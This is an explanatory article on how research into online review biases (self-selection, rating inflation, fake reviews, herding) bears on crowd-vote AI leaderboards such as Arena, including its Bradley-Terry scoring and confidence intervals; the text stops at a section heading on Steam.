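# What research on online reviews says about AI leaderboards built on crowd votes

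## How star ratings and pairwise votes become scores

A crowd-vote leaderboard is a public ranking of AI models based on votes that anyone can cast. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two anonymous models, and picks the better one. The site uses millions of these choices to calculate a score for each model. The largest of these leaderboards is Arena, which began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley (Constantin, 2026, *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*). It was first called Chatbot Arena, then LMArena, and has been called Arena since January 2026.

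Readers tend to take a high Arena score as a sign that a model is good in general, and perhaps also reliable or safe. Whether they are right to do so depends on the score's validity, the degree to which it tracks the property they take it to measure. The same question came up much earlier for online reviews. Shops, travel sites and marketplaces have asked customers for star ratings since the 1990s, and economists and marketing researchers have spent more than two decades measuring the errors in those ratings. Their findings may not apply to Arena, because the two systems collect different judgments under different conditions.

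### Star ratings

A star rating usually follows a purchase, such as a kettle or a weekend flat rental. The platform invites the customer to rate it, most often from one to five stars, and the customer can ignore the invitation. Airbnb takes reviews only from guests with a booking, while Google Maps accepts a rating from anyone with an account. The platform averages the ratings it receives and shows the result beside the item, normally with the number of ratings, so later customers see it before they buy and again before they rate.

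Star ratings stop at five, so a delighted customer and a merely contented one may both give five stars. This also means that an average near five can fall much further than it can rise. If 40 customers have rated a kettle and the average is 4.5, one more five-star rating raises it to 4.51, while a one-star rating lowers it to 4.41.

Each customer also decides for themselves what four stars mean. The average counts every four-star rating equally, no matter who gave it or when. Some platforms give recent or verified ratings more weight, which helps with stale or fake ones but doesn't give raters a common standard.

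### One battle on Arena

Arena calls a single comparison a battle. According to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, the user types a prompt on any subject and gets answers from two anonymous models. The user can ask the same pair as many follow-up questions as they like, then votes for either answer or a tie. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, and the next prompt goes to a newly drawn pair.

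Arena voters learn the models' names only after voting, so they can't take back a vote when they find out that the losing answer came from a favourite company. According to its *FAQ*, Arena excludes any vote cast after the names are known. Arena also lets users choose the two models themselves, but it leaves those votes out of the public ranking.

Users choose the task, and Arena chooses which models compete. Under the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, every battle includes at least one publicly available model, and at least a fifth of battles include two. The other model may be a private variant, an unreleased version that a developer tests under a code name before choosing which version to publish. Public models mostly have equal chances of selection, with some adjustments, and Arena reweights the votes so that a model doesn't gain from appearing more often.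 Arena lists a model only after it has at least 1,000 votes. If those votes date from before the model's release, Arena marks the score as preliminary until the model has enough new ones.

According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, in March 2026 the site began turning one in ten ordinary chats with a chosen model into a battle between two random ones, and it has counted those votes since 12 May. The people in these chats hadn't come to judge models. Their prompts are longer and harder, more of them involve coding, and their votes include no ties. Although the models' names were hidden, Arena found two new biases in the votes, one toward the answer on the left and one toward models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier part of the conversation. It added a term to the calculation for each bias to estimate and remove its effect.

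### From votes to scores

A vote records only that one answer beat another. To get from there to a ranking, Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from the 1950s for experiments in which people compare things two at a time. Every language model receives a score *s*, and the chance that model A beats model B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((s_B − s_A) / 400))

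The 400 is a convention from chess ratings. It means that a lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of 10 to 1, or a win in about 91% of battles. Small leads are worth much less than they look. For a 30-point lead the odds are 10^(30/400), about 1.19 to 1, so the higher-placed model should win 1.19/2.19 of the battles between the two, or 54%. (These percentages leave ties aside.)

In early September 2026, the top two models in the text ranking were 2 points apart. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly digest of Arena's rankings from a Chinese technology site, listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 1507 and the older Claude Opus 4.6 at 1505. Under the formula, Fable 5 should win 50.3% of battles between them. By 22 November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was first with 1527, and the top ten places on the text ranking of Arena (2026) spanned 26 points. The tenth-place model should beat the leader about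 46% of the time. Voters show a clear preference for the leader only over models further down the list, such as IBM's small Granite 4.1 8B, at 1305, which the leader should beat 78% of the time.

Chess federations use the related Elo system, which adjusts two players' ratings after each game, so the order of the games affects the result. The Bradley-Terry calculation uses all the votes together. It finds the scores that make the recorded votes most probable by maximising the sum, over all battles, of log P(winner beats loser). Each new vote goes into the next run and can slightly shift many scores, including those of models that were not in that battle.

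This also lets Arena rank models that have never been compared directly. If A beats B in 60% of battles, A is about 70 points ahead. If B also beats C in 60%, A should lead C by about 141 points and win 69% of their battles, even if nobody has voted on that pair. With 427 models there are 90,951 possible pairs, so this greatly reduces the number of votes needed. The method assumes that the crowd's preferences fit on a single scale. If voters prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, no set of scores can match all three preferences, and the calculation returns a compromise. Arena says it chose this approach because the method has a long record with paired comparisons, is quick to compute, and can easily include extra terms such as style control, which adjusts for the length and formatting of answers.

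*Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) explains that a draw in an Elo-type system pulls the two ratings together, lowering the higher one and raising the lower one. Arena's early site had one button for a tie and another for "both are bad". A user in *Human level representation?*, a discussion thread on the AI platform Hugging Face, quoted the Elo code of that period, which scored both buttons as half a win for each side. So a voter who found both answers excellent had the same effect on the ranking as one who found both useless.

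Arena's standard text ranking includes ties, but Arena also computes a version without them, which shows how ties affect the spread of scores. In autumn 2026, the gap between first and tenth place was 29 points with ties and 36 without. Excluding ties reduced the second-place model's vote count by about a quarter, from 20,779 to 15,792.

The oddity of the two buttons comes from a general property of the method. Adding 100 points to every score would change no prediction, so only the gaps between them carry information. A star average is at least meant to show whether a kettle is any good, while Arena scores show which of two answers people would probably prefer. If both answers contain the same false statement, choosing between them can't record the error.

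### Confidence intervals and ties

Scores estimated from votes are uncertain, and Arena publishes a margin of error with each one. For the week of 23 to 29 November 2026, IT之家 listed the top of the text ranking as follows.

| Place | Model | Score | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 1527 ±10 | 4,255 |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 1520 ±5 | 28,856 |
| 3 | Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 1512 ±8 | 5,611 |
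| 4 | Muse Wonder (Meta) | 1512 ±6 | 17,102 |
| 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 1507 ±6 | 18,959 |

The margin gives a confidence interval, which for the leader is 1517 to 1537. The worked example in *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's open-source code behind the ranking, uses the usual 95% level. At that level, if Arena repeatedly collected new sets of votes and computed an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the score that an unlimited number of such votes would produce.

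More votes narrow the interval, but with diminishing returns. For a model that meets evenly matched opponents whose scores are already well known, the 95% margin is roughly 681 divided by the square root of the number of votes. That gives ±10.4 for the leader's 4,255 votes and ±4.0 for the runner-up's 28,856, close to the published 10 and 5. A rank based on few votes means almost nothing. In one ranking from LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025), the first-place model had 179 votes and a margin of 47 points, and its true position could have been anywhere from 1st to 38th. A margin of one point would take about 460,000 votes for a single model, and no model in the November top ten had more than 84,109. September's 2-point lead, with margins of 5 and 4 points, was far too small to show which model was ahead.

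Arena expresses the uncertainty about a model's position as a rank spread, the best and worst ranks the model could have based on all the models' intervals. The best rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above this model's interval. The worst is one plus the number of other models whose upper end lies above this model's lower end. Gemini 4 Carbon's best rank in the table is first, since no interval lies entirely above its own. Its worst rank is fourth, because three other models reach above its lower end of 1517 (Argon to 1525, Neon to 1520, Muse Wonder to 1518). Claude Opus 5.5, with an interval from 1501 to 1513, could be no higher than third.

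Arena regards two models as tied when their rank spreads overlap. Under this generous rule, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5 count as tied in these figures because both could be third or fourth, even though their intervals do not touch. The rank column still gives each model its own number, which is the number most likely to appear in headlines.

All of this deals with one kind of error, the luck of which votes came in. A confidence interval doesn't measure whether the voters resemble the people a reader has in mind, or whether they voted honestly. If the votes are biased, collecting ten times as many like them narrows the interval around the wrong number.

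### The size of Arena, and its relatives

Luck matters less as votes accumulate, and Arena has many votes. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, an old version of its rules, gives a launch date of May 2023 and a total of over 800,000 votes on more than 90 models. On 22 November 2026, Arena's text ranking alone had 9,241,799 votes on 427 models. Across the platform, Arena reports more than 10 million monthly users, 700 million conversations and 82 million votes. Its annualised revenue has reached $100 million.

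Separate leaderboards cover web development, search, documents, and the understanding, making and editing of images and video. Within the text ranking, Arena sorts prompts into eight occupational fields, including medicine, law and mathematics, and identifies the 5.5% of prompts it considers expert-level. Its newer ranking of agents (models that carry out tasks in several steps) uses signals from users' sessions, such as retries and downloaded files, rather than preference votes alone.

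Other sites have borrowed the format. SciArena, from the Allen Institute for AI, collects researchers' votes on answers to scientific questions, and Design Arena collects votes on AI-made designs. TTS Arena ranks programs that turn text into speech. Its voters hear two anonymous clips of the same sentence and pick the one that sounds more human. Its rules are stricter than Arena's. Voters need an account at least 30 days old and must listen to enough of each clip before they can vote. Votes count only if the sentence came from the site's own pool, whereas Arena lets voters choose the task. TTS Arena argues that knowing a program's name changes how people hear its voice, and that choosing between two clips is easier and more reliable than grading one.

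### The two designs compared

| | Typical star rating | Arena battle |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of judgment | Absolute: one item against the rater's own standard | Comparative: one answer against another to the same prompt |
| Seller or developer | Known | Hidden until after the vote |
| Earlier ratings | On display beside the item | Public, but the voter doesn't know which scores belong to the two answers |
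| Who picks the task | The rater, who chose the item and usually paid for it | The user writes the prompt; Arena draws the models |
| Cost of a bad rating to the rater | Often none; where sellers can identify or rate their customers, an awkward exchange or a bad rating in return | Practically none; Arena removes identities before it shares data with developers |

The research on reviews deals mainly with four distortions. Self-selection means that the people who rate, or the things they choose to rate, differ systematically from the population a reader cares about. Rating inflation is a rise in scores caused by raters lowering their standards, without any gain in satisfaction. Strategic manipulation means supplying ratings, prompts or entries to change a ranking rather than to report an opinion. Herding occurs when raters move their judgments toward ratings others have already given.

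## Records from review sites: who rates, why scores rise, and fake reviews

Review sites keep years of ratings, which researchers have used to study self-selection, inflation and manipulation on a larger scale than is possible in a laboratory. These records show what raters posted, but not whether they meant it or what customers who posted nothing thought. So researchers add a second measurement, such as ratings from people who were all asked for one, scores given in private, or reviews of the same hotel on another site.

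### Why so many ratings are fives and ones

Amazon products tend to get many five-star ratings, a smaller number of one-star ratings and few in between. Marketing researchers call this the J-shaped distribution. *Why do Online Product Reviews have a J-shaped Distribution?* (Hu, Pavlou and Zhang, 2007) documented it in about 4.25 million reviews of books, DVDs and videos, collected in 2005. In each category, between 72% and 78% of the ratings were four or five stars. Among products with at least 20 reviews, more than 90% had more five-star than one-star ratings.

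Products with an average of about three stars also had ratings piled up at both ends. A three-star average usually meant that many buyers loved the product and some hated it, and rarely that they agreed it was ordinary. Hu and colleagues also ran formal tests, which rejected a bell curve for every product. These tests add little to the simple counts, because ratings limited to five whole numbers can't follow a bell curve exactly.

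Two kinds of self-selection could produce the J-shaped distribution of ratings. The first, which Hu, Pavlou and Zhang (2017) call acquisition bias, raises the average because people who expect to dislike a product mostly don't buy it and so don't rate it. The second, under-reporting bias, leaves few ratings in the middle of the scale because buyers with strong feelings write reviews and buyers with moderate feelings don't.

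Hu and colleagues wanted to see what ratings look like when raters don't select themselves. They gave 66 students a randomly chosen music CD and asked all of them to rate it on a website built to resemble Amazon, and 60 did.

| | Students | Amazon reviewers of the same CD |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 3.12 | 3.54 |
| Five stars | 3% | Almost half |
| One star | 7% | 17% |

The students' ratings were roughly bell-shaped, with over 90% between two and four stars. Students who felt more strongly about the CD also said they would be more willing to review it on Amazon (a correlation of 0.62). The ratings are good evidence that people don't naturally hold extreme opinions about everything they hear, but they come from one group of students rating one CD that none of them had chosen to buy. The experiment also removed both biases at once, so it can't show how much each contributes.

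Hu and colleagues also built a model of how the biases combine. A product has quality q, and each customer values it at u = q + v, where v is a matter of personal taste. Tastes follow a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Customers buy only if u is at least the price. Buyers then post a review only if u falls below a lower threshold or above an upper one, and the review honestly reports u. As reviews accumulate, their average approaches

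q + σ × [φ(H) − φ(L) + φ(P)] / [Φ(L) − Φ(P) + 1 − Φ(H)]

P, L and H are the price, lower threshold and upper threshold, each measured in standard deviations from q. The function φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point, and Φ is the share of the area under the curve to the left of that point.

Suppose that people don't buy a product if their valuation of it is over one standard deviation (σ) below average, and that buyers whose valuation is within half a standard deviation of the average don't post reviews. Then P = −1, L = −0.5 and H = 0.5, and the average review is 0.53σ too high. If every buyer posted a review, the error would be 0.29σ. If everyone bought the product and only people near the average stayed silent, the error would be zero, because the missing opinions would be spread evenly on both sides of the average. In this example, under-reporting causes no error by itself,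 but it nearly doubles the error from acquisition bias.

The model assumes that buyers know in advance exactly how much they will like the product, so nobody regrets a purchase. It doesn't account for disappointments such as a kettle that breaks within a week.

### What silence meant on eBay

In the CD experiment, people gave opinions that would normally have gone unrecorded, but only because they were asked. Dellarocas and Wood (2006), in *The Sound of Silence in Online Feedback*, tried to infer such opinions from existing records. They collected records of 51,062 eBay auctions of rare coins held between April and September 2002. Buyers and sellers could each rate the other as positive, neutral or negative. Buyers left a rating in 68% of the auctions, and 99% of those ratings were positive.

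The method treats silence as information. Buyers stayed silent in 32% of auctions and sellers in 23%. If they had decided independently, both would have been silent in about 7% of auctions, but both were silent in 11.8%. Something about the trade, or about the other side's behaviour, was keeping both quiet.

Dellarocas and Wood assumed that each trader privately found the trade good, mediocre or bad, and that this judgment affected how likely the trader was to report it. They also used the timing of ratings, since problems take longer to surface than successes and one side's rating may change the other's willingness to post. They then estimated by computer the satisfaction and reporting rates that made the whole set of records most probable.

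| Buyer's private experience | Estimated share of buyers | Chance of reporting it if the seller has not yet posted |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | 78.9% | 67.7% |
| Mildly dissatisfied | 20.4% | 2.6% |
| Very dissatisfied | 0.7% | 78.6% (95% interval 51.5% to 97.0%) |

By these estimates, about one eBay buyer in five was unhappy with the trade, even though 99% of the recorded ratings were positive. Buyers with moderate opinions tended not to post them, as on Amazon, but very bad trades were so rare that eBay's ratings had no visible second peak at the bottom of the scale.

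Courtesy and fear of retaliation explain part of the silence. After a seller posted a positive rating, satisfied buyers became 3.3 times as likely to post at any given moment, while mildly dissatisfied buyers became about a third as likely. Very dissatisfied buyers became 2.5 times as likely to post. They may have been waiting until the seller could no longer retaliate, since a seller could rate a buyer only once per trade.

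The 79% is a model's estimate, and Dellarocas and Wood had no survey of buyers to check it against. The model assumes that traders who posted feedback told the truth and that the delays follow a particular mathematical form. Still, the estimate is a good reason for eBay to show how many of a trader's deals ended without feedback, as they suggest. Most conversations on Arena also end without a vote, although some of them are ordinary chats rather than battles.

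### Occasional and regular raters

Schoenmueller, Netzer and Stahl (2020) report in *The polarity of online reviews* that Amazon supplied the data for 30 of 64 studies of numerical ratings covered by recent meta-analyses. They compiled more than 280 million reviews from 25 platforms to find out whether ratings on other sites look the same. They measure polarity as the share of ratings at the two ends of the scale, which would be 40% on a five-star site if people used every rating equally often.

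More than two-thirds of the platforms were above that level, among them Amazon, Airbnb and Google's restaurant reviews. The beer site RateBeer, the film site MovieLens and Netflix were below 30%. The best predictor of polarity was the number of reviews a typical reviewer had written, which accounted for 39% of the variation between platforms. People who rate nearly every beer they drink will rate plenty of ordinary ones, whereas someone who has written only one review probably had an unusually good or bad experience.

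With so few platforms, other differences between them could explain the pattern, so Schoenmueller and colleagues repeated the comparison within Yelp. For the same restaurants, infrequent reviewers gave one or five stars 56.5% of the time, against 36.1% for frequent reviewers. In a survey of 95 Yelp reviewers, those who wrote more reviews also reviewed a larger share of the restaurants they visited, which suggests that they didn't write more only because they ate out more.

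This explains extreme ratings better than high ones. At most of the restaurants where the two groups differed, the frequent reviewers gave a higher share of positive ratings. Getting occasional customers to review everything would fill in the middle of the scale but might not lower the average.

Stoikov, Borzillo and Raub (2024), in *Picky Eaters Make for Better Raters*, found a similar divide in 4.7 million Yelp restaurant reviews. Users with fewer than five ratings mostly gave five stars, with a second peak at one star. Among users with five or more ratings, the most common rating was four stars. But these experienced raters still differed in how strict they were. The most generous quarter gave more than 4.33 stars on average and the strictest quarter less than 3.38, so four stars is a mild complaint from a generous rater but high praise from a strict one.

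The strict raters were also better at picking out restaurants with a top Yelp score. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because that score was the average of everyone's Yelp ratings, and Stoikov and colleagues had no separate measure of food quality.

Biased ratings can still be useful. Hui, Klein and Stahl (2024), in *Learning from Online Ratings*, fitted a model to eBay's internal data and found that after 25 transactions buyers could tell a seller's type more than 95% of the time. Bad sellers still get more complaints than good ones, even if every seller gets too few. Hu and colleagues found that shoppers also partly correct for the biases themselves, by looking at the spread of ratings as well as the average.

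Self-selection distorts a ranking when it raises some competitors' ratings more than others', for instance when one restaurant attracts generous raters and the restaurant next door attracts strict ones. If it raises every rating by the same amount, the order doesn't change.

### Rating inflation in a freelance marketplace

Self-selection can explain why ratings are high, but it less easily explains why they keep rising. In *Reputation Inflation*, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2019) followed ratings for more than nine years in a large online labour market, which Stoikov and colleagues identify as oDesk. Employers hired freelancers for remote work such as programming, design and data entry. After each job, the employer rated the freelancer from one to five on six criteria, including skills, quality and communication, and the site combined these scores into a star rating.

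The average rose from 3.74 stars at the beginning of 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016. The share of contracts with a perfect rating rose from 33% to 85%. (According to the paper's introduction, this took six years, but the ratings the paper charts span more than nine.) Low ratings, nearly 30% of the total at the start, practically disappeared. Almost half of the increase in the average came in 2007.

Employers choosing when to stay silent are unlikely to have caused the rise, since 82% left feedback over the site's history. Ratings also rose among first-time employers, first-time workers, cheap jobs and expensive ones, so a change in the mix of users or jobs doesn't explain it either. Filippas and colleagues found rising ratings in all four of the other marketplaces they obtained data from: another labour market, a home-sharing site, a rental site and a site for services.

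None of this proves inflation, because freelancers may have become better at their work, or the site better at matching them with employers. To distinguish such improvements from lower standards, researchers need a measure of satisfaction that employers had less reason to exaggerate.

In April 2013, the site began asking employers whether they would hire the freelancer again for a similar project. It told them that neither the freelancer nor other employers would see the answer.

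| Would you hire this freelancer again? | Share of employers | Public rating above 4.75 stars |
|---|---|---|
| Definitely yes | 65.7% | 95.7% |
| Probably yes | 19.4% | 71.3% |
| Probably not | 8.3% | 34.3% |
| Definitely not | 6.6% | 15.7% |

Among employers who would definitely not rehire the worker, 28.4% publicly gave four stars or more. Hardly any employers publicly criticised a worker they had praised in private.

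This shows that public ratings were flattering, but not that they were becoming more so. In June 2014 the site replaced the question with a private score from 0 to 10, which could be compared with the public rating over time. Between then and February 2015, the average private score fell while the average public rating rose slightly, even though the same employers gave both for the same contracts. If the work had been getting better, both should have risen.

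### Measuring inflation with the text of reviews

The private scores covered only a short period, long after the steepest rise. But employers had written comments from the beginning, so Filippas and colleagues used the comments to estimate how much of the whole increase was inflation.

The researchers trained a statistical model on 1,492 comments from the first three months of their data to predict the star rating from the words, then applied it to all later comments. In effect, the model estimates the rating an early employer would have given alongside a later comment. If employers became happier, their comments should become warmer and the predicted rating should rise. Any further rise in the actual rating comes from employers giving more stars for the same words.

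Actual ratings rose from 3.96 to 4.86 stars, while predicted ratings rose only to 4.25. So warmer comments accounted for 0.29 of the 0.90-star increase, and the remaining 0.61, or 67.7% using unrounded figures, was inflation. Training on a larger set of 10,555 comments from a later period gave an estimate of 56.6%.

In a third calculation, which needed no predictive model, Filippas and colleagues compared the ratings that accompanied 7,300 pairs of identical sentences, one from 2008 and one from 2015. The later ratings were 0.11 stars higher on average. Overall ratings had risen by 0.21 stars between those years, so by this estimate inflation accounted for about 52% of the rise. Ratings rose for complaints as well as praise, and even "terrible" came with a higher rating in 2015.

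Filippas and colleagues regard these figures as lower limits because written praise can inflate too. If employers now call work "great" that they would once have called "good", the model counts the change as greater satisfaction. But the text methods could also overestimate inflation. Employers who write "good job" may be anywhere from content to delighted. If more of them became delighted but kept writing the same words, their ratings would rise with no change in standards, and both text methods would wrongly count the rise as inflation. The three estimates make it likely that inflation was a large part of the increase, but they don't establish that it was at least half. The abstract of the published version, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2022), attributes "much of the observed increase" to inflation and gives no percentage.

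A more direct test came in March 2015, when the site began to show private scores on workers' profiles, combined in batches of five so that a worker usually couldn't tell who had given which score. Until then, the private scores had stayed close to what the written comments predicted. Afterwards the scores began to rise, while the tone of the comments hardly changed. Across almost 900,000 contracts, the gap between actual and predicted scores grew by an average of 0.13 points on the ten-point scale.

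That effect is small, about 8% of the standard deviation of the gap, but it was still growing by 0.011 points a month. At that rate, the average would reach the maximum in about seven years. Filippas and colleagues point out that the growth would probably slow before then, as it had for the public ratings. The site also made the change for everyone at once, so there was no unaffected group for comparison. Still, a sudden improvement in freelancers' work should have shown up in the comments.

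### What a bad rating costs the person who gives it

Filippas and colleagues explain all this by the unpleasant consequences of a bad rating for the person who gives it. A poor rating on a freelance site can lose a worker future jobs, and the employer who gave it may then get an angry message, lose the worker's cooperation or feel guilty. In a survey by the site, 20% of employers said they had felt pressure to leave more positive feedback. Workers could not retaliate with a bad rating of their own, because the site revealed both sides' ratings at the same time. The batched scores rose even though workers could seldom identify the rater, which suggests that reluctance to harm workers is an important reason employers avoid bad ratings.

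This explains why ratings are too high. Filippas and colleagues add that ratings rise because the meaning of each one depends on what everyone else gives. A four is a compliment when many workers have three stars, but it harms a worker once nearly everyone has five. A considerate employer who would once have given a four then gives a five, which makes fours even rarer and more harmful.

They also set out a mathematical model. After a bad job, an employer gains a benefit b from telling the truth. A bad rating lowers the worker's next wage by Δw, and the employer feels a fraction c of that loss. The employer gives a good rating anyway if

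b ≤ c × Δw

The wage loss depends on how honest other employers are:

Δw = θ(1 − θ)(q_H − q_L)² / (k − pk²)

In this formula, θ is the share of workers who are good, q_H and q_L are the chances that a good worker and a weak worker complete a job successfully, k is the overall chance of failure, and p is the share of employers who honestly report a failure. In a market where half the workers are good and succeed 90% of the time, while the other half succeed 50% of the time, a bad rating costs the worker 0.19 of the value of a successful job if all employers are honest. If no employers are honest, any bad rating that did appear would cost 0.13.

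In the model, the penalty for a bad rating shrinks as dishonesty spreads, because employers stop believing good ratings and pay less for them. This is the opposite of the spiral in the verbal explanation, where a bad rating becomes increasingly damaging. The model has only two ratings, good and bad, so it can't represent a four-star rating changing from praise to criticism. It still explains why employers begin to rate dishonestly, and why inflation is fast at first and then levels off. The spiral is plausible for a five-star scale, but the argument for it is only verbal.

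Filippas and colleagues also found that the ratings had become less informative, as one would expect when nearly everyone has five stars. Noise accounted for about 32% of the variation in ratings in 2007 and 70% by 2016, and differences between workers explained the rest. This calculation assumes that the real differences between workers stayed about the same size.

If this account is right, rating inflation should be worst where raters deal with individuals, and mild or absent where they rate things. Filippas and colleagues cite several studies of product and film ratings in which averages are lower and sometimes fall over time. Arena voters are more like people who rate films, since they judge anonymous text and don't have to face a developer afterwards.

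### Fake reviews

Unlike inflated ratings, which come from real customers, fake reviews are a form of strategic manipulation. Researchers can't count them directly because a competent fake looks like an honest review, so economists have looked for places where businesses would benefit from cheating and checked whether suspicious ratings appear there.

In *Promotional Reviews*, Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier (2014) compared reviews of the same hotels on two travel sites. Expedia accepted reviews only from people who had booked through the site, while anyone could post on TripAdvisor, so a fake review cost much less to post there. The two sites may also attract different travellers, so a difference between a hotel's ratings is not enough to show that reviews were faked. The researchers therefore examined which kinds of hotel had the largest differences.

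Independent hotels whose owners had no other hotels had more five-star reviews on TripAdvisor, relative to Expedia, than chain hotels did. These owners have a lot to gain from good reviews because travellers don't already know their hotels, and they have less to lose than the owner of a large chain, where a scandal could spread to other hotels. Hotels near these independents also had more one- and two-star reviews on TripAdvisor, relative to Expedia, than hotels near chain hotels did. That difference is hard to explain by TripAdvisor users being harsher in general. The study can't identify any individual review as fake, and some of the difference could come from the kinds of guest who book independent hotels through Expedia.

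Luca and Zervas (2016), in *Fake It Till You Make It*, used Yelp's own software to identify suspicious reviews. It had filtered out about 16% of more than 300,000 reviews of Boston-area restaurants, and the filtered reviews were more extreme than the rest. Restaurants received more suspicious praise when they had few reviews or had recently received bad ones, and chains received less of it. Suspicious criticism increased when a restaurant faced more competition.

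A business with few reviews has the most to gain from fake ones, because each one moves its average more. A restaurant with 40 ratings averaging 4.5 needs ten fake five-star ratings to reach 4.6, while a restaurant with 4,000 ratings and the same average needs 1,000.

The weakness of this approach is that the filter can remove honest reviews. Stoikov and colleagues found that Yelp users with few ratings give a lot of ones and fives, so a filter that is stricter with new accounts would remove extreme reviews whether or not they were fake. Luca and Zervas therefore also studied businesses that a Yelp sting operation had caught trying to buy reviews, and the results supported the main findings about who cheats.

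He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2022), in *The Market for Fake Reviews*, directly observed Amazon sellers recruiting reviewers in private Facebook groups. A recruit bought the product, posted a five-star review and then received a refund from the seller. Because the purchase was real, the review could carry Amazon's verified-purchase label. A rule like Expedia's makes a fake review more expensive, but a seller willing to give away the product can still get one. Schoenmueller and colleagues also found no sign that platforms with verified reviews had less extreme ratings.

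He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio tracked about 1,500 products from these groups. Some already had many reviews and high ratings, so sellers of established products were cheating too. Average ratings and the number of reviews rose while a seller was recruiting reviewers. After the recruiting stopped, ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews increased, especially for new products. This suggests that most of the products were poor and that real customers were reporting problems the fake reviews had hidden.

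Fake reviews can be worth buying even if they raise a product's rating only temporarily. The study used a brief change in Amazon's enforcement to separate the effect of fake reviews from the effects of advertising and price cuts, and found that manipulated ratings caused a large increase in sales. Amazon deleted many of the fake reviews, but typically only after more than three months, when the seller had already made the extra sales.

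## Experiments on review sites: herding, prompting and scale design

A restaurant with a high rating tends to collect more high ratings. The food may be good, or new customers may be copying earlier ratings, and the site's records would look much the same either way. To separate the two explanations, researchers have to change something themselves, such as the first rating, the invitation to review or the wording of the scale, and choose at random who gets which version. A platform's sudden change to its own rules can sometimes work nearly as well.

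### A random first vote

For *Social Influence Bias* (2013), Muchnik, Aral and Taylor ran a five-month experiment on a news-discussion site where users vote comments up or down. They took about 101,000 comments and randomly gave some of them a first upvote or downvote. Because the assignment was random, the groups of comments were equally good on average, so any later difference between them came from that first vote.

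The next person to see a comment with a random up-vote was 32% more likely to up-vote it. This is a relative increase, so if 5% of viewers would up-vote an untouched comment, 6.6% would up-vote a treated one. The advantage accumulated, and treated comments ended with ratings 25% higher on average.

Random down-votes had no such lasting effect. Some users followed them, but others responded by voting the comment up, and the two reactions eventually cancelled out. On a site like this, someone who wants to manipulate ratings gains more from early up-votes on their own comments than from early down-votes on other people's.

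A first vote could raise later ratings by changing people's opinions or by drawing in people who would have voted positively anyway. Muchnik and his co-authors could look for both effects because they could follow the same users over time. Taylor reports in the blog post *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* that there was little evidence that the treatment attracted a different type of voter. The proportion of up-votes changed within the same groups of users, so at least part of the effect was a change of opinion. The treated comments also drew more votes overall, and on a site where people mostly vote up, more votes mean a higher score.

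According to MIT News, herding on this site appeared in comments on politics, culture and society, and business, but not in those on economics, IT, "fun" or general news. The economist Matthew Jackson asked whether the topics' subjectivity or emotional content might explain the difference, which can't be determined from the experiment. Duncan Watts, who studies social influence, asked whether the positive bias was specific to this site or common to social feedback in general.

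Watts ran the best-known earlier experiment in 2006 with Matthew Salganik and Peter Dodds. They put songs by unknown bands on a website and assigned visitors at random to separate groups. In most groups, visitors saw how often earlier members of their own group had downloaded each song, while a comparison group saw no counts. All the groups started from zero, yet different songs became hits in different groups, which should not have happened if only quality mattered. Success was also more unequal when people could see the counts. The best songs seldom did badly and the worst seldom did well, but much of the order in between was due to luck.

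The music experiment replayed the same contest several times, so it shows how much early luck can affect a whole ranking. Muchnik and colleagues measured the influence of a single vote and, by testing down-votes as well, found that people resist some of it. *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* describes feedback that could make an undeserved lead last. Each person who follows the crowd to the worse option makes it more popular, which puts more pressure on the next person.

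### What happens when a site asks for reviews

Most customers never write a review, so many sites send reminders. Researchers can also use reminders to find out why so many reviews are extreme. One explanation is that people enjoy writing about wonderful or terrible experiences more than ordinary ones. *What Drives Extremity Bias in Online Reviews?* (Brandes, Godes and Mayzlin, 2019) proposes that people with ordinary experiences forget sooner.

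In their model, a customer posts a review on any given day with probability r. A customer who hasn't posted drops out for good, by forgetting or losing interest, with probability φ. The chance that the customer ever posts is then

r / [1 − (1 − r)(1 − φ)]

Suppose every customer still interested in reviewing has a 1% chance of posting each day, but 5% of those with extreme experiences lose interest each day, compared with 10% of those with moderate experiences. About 17% of customers with extreme experiences will eventually post, compared with 9% of those with moderate ones. Extreme opinions are then over-represented by almost two to one, even though the remaining customers are all equally willing to write on any given day.

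The two explanations predict different responses to a reminder. If people with moderate experiences have mostly forgotten to write a review, a reminder email brings many of them back and the share of extreme reviews should fall. If they remember but don't care to write, most of the people who respond will again be those with strong feelings.

Between June and September 2017, a large European travel site sent customers their first review reminder one, two, five or nine days after their trip ended, choosing the delay at random for each customer. The data cover 189,842 hotel bookings and 35,238 reviews on a six-point scale. Brandes and colleagues counted scores of 1, 2, 3 and 6 as extreme.

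Among reviews posted on the first day after a trip, 55% were extreme in the group that had received the email, against 61% in the groups still waiting for it. Comparing reviews from the same day rules out memories becoming less extreme over time as the explanation. Very good and very bad scores both became less common relative to moderate ones, and these changes mostly cancelled out in the average, so a site that tracked only its average score would have missed the effect.

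The result supports forgetting as one cause, but the pleasure of sharing strong opinions could be another. The email might also have changed what people wrote, though it probably didn't make their opinions milder, because reviews written after it were shorter but used more emotional and more positive wording.

Payment can draw reviews from people who don't respond to a reminder. *Tit for Tat?* (Holtz and Fradkin, 2020) describes an experiment on Airbnb guests who had gone many days without reviewing their stay. Half were offered a $25 coupon for a review. The offer raised the review rate by 70% and lowered the share of five-star reviews by eight percentage points, so the silent guests had been less happy than those who reviewed without the offer.

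Fradkin and Holtz (2022), in *Do Incentives to Review Help the Market?*, studied coupons offered for reviewing listings that had no reviews. The extra reviews were more negative on average, but the added information did not change the number of nights sold or improve the quality of transactions.

### Steam's prompt after three hours of play

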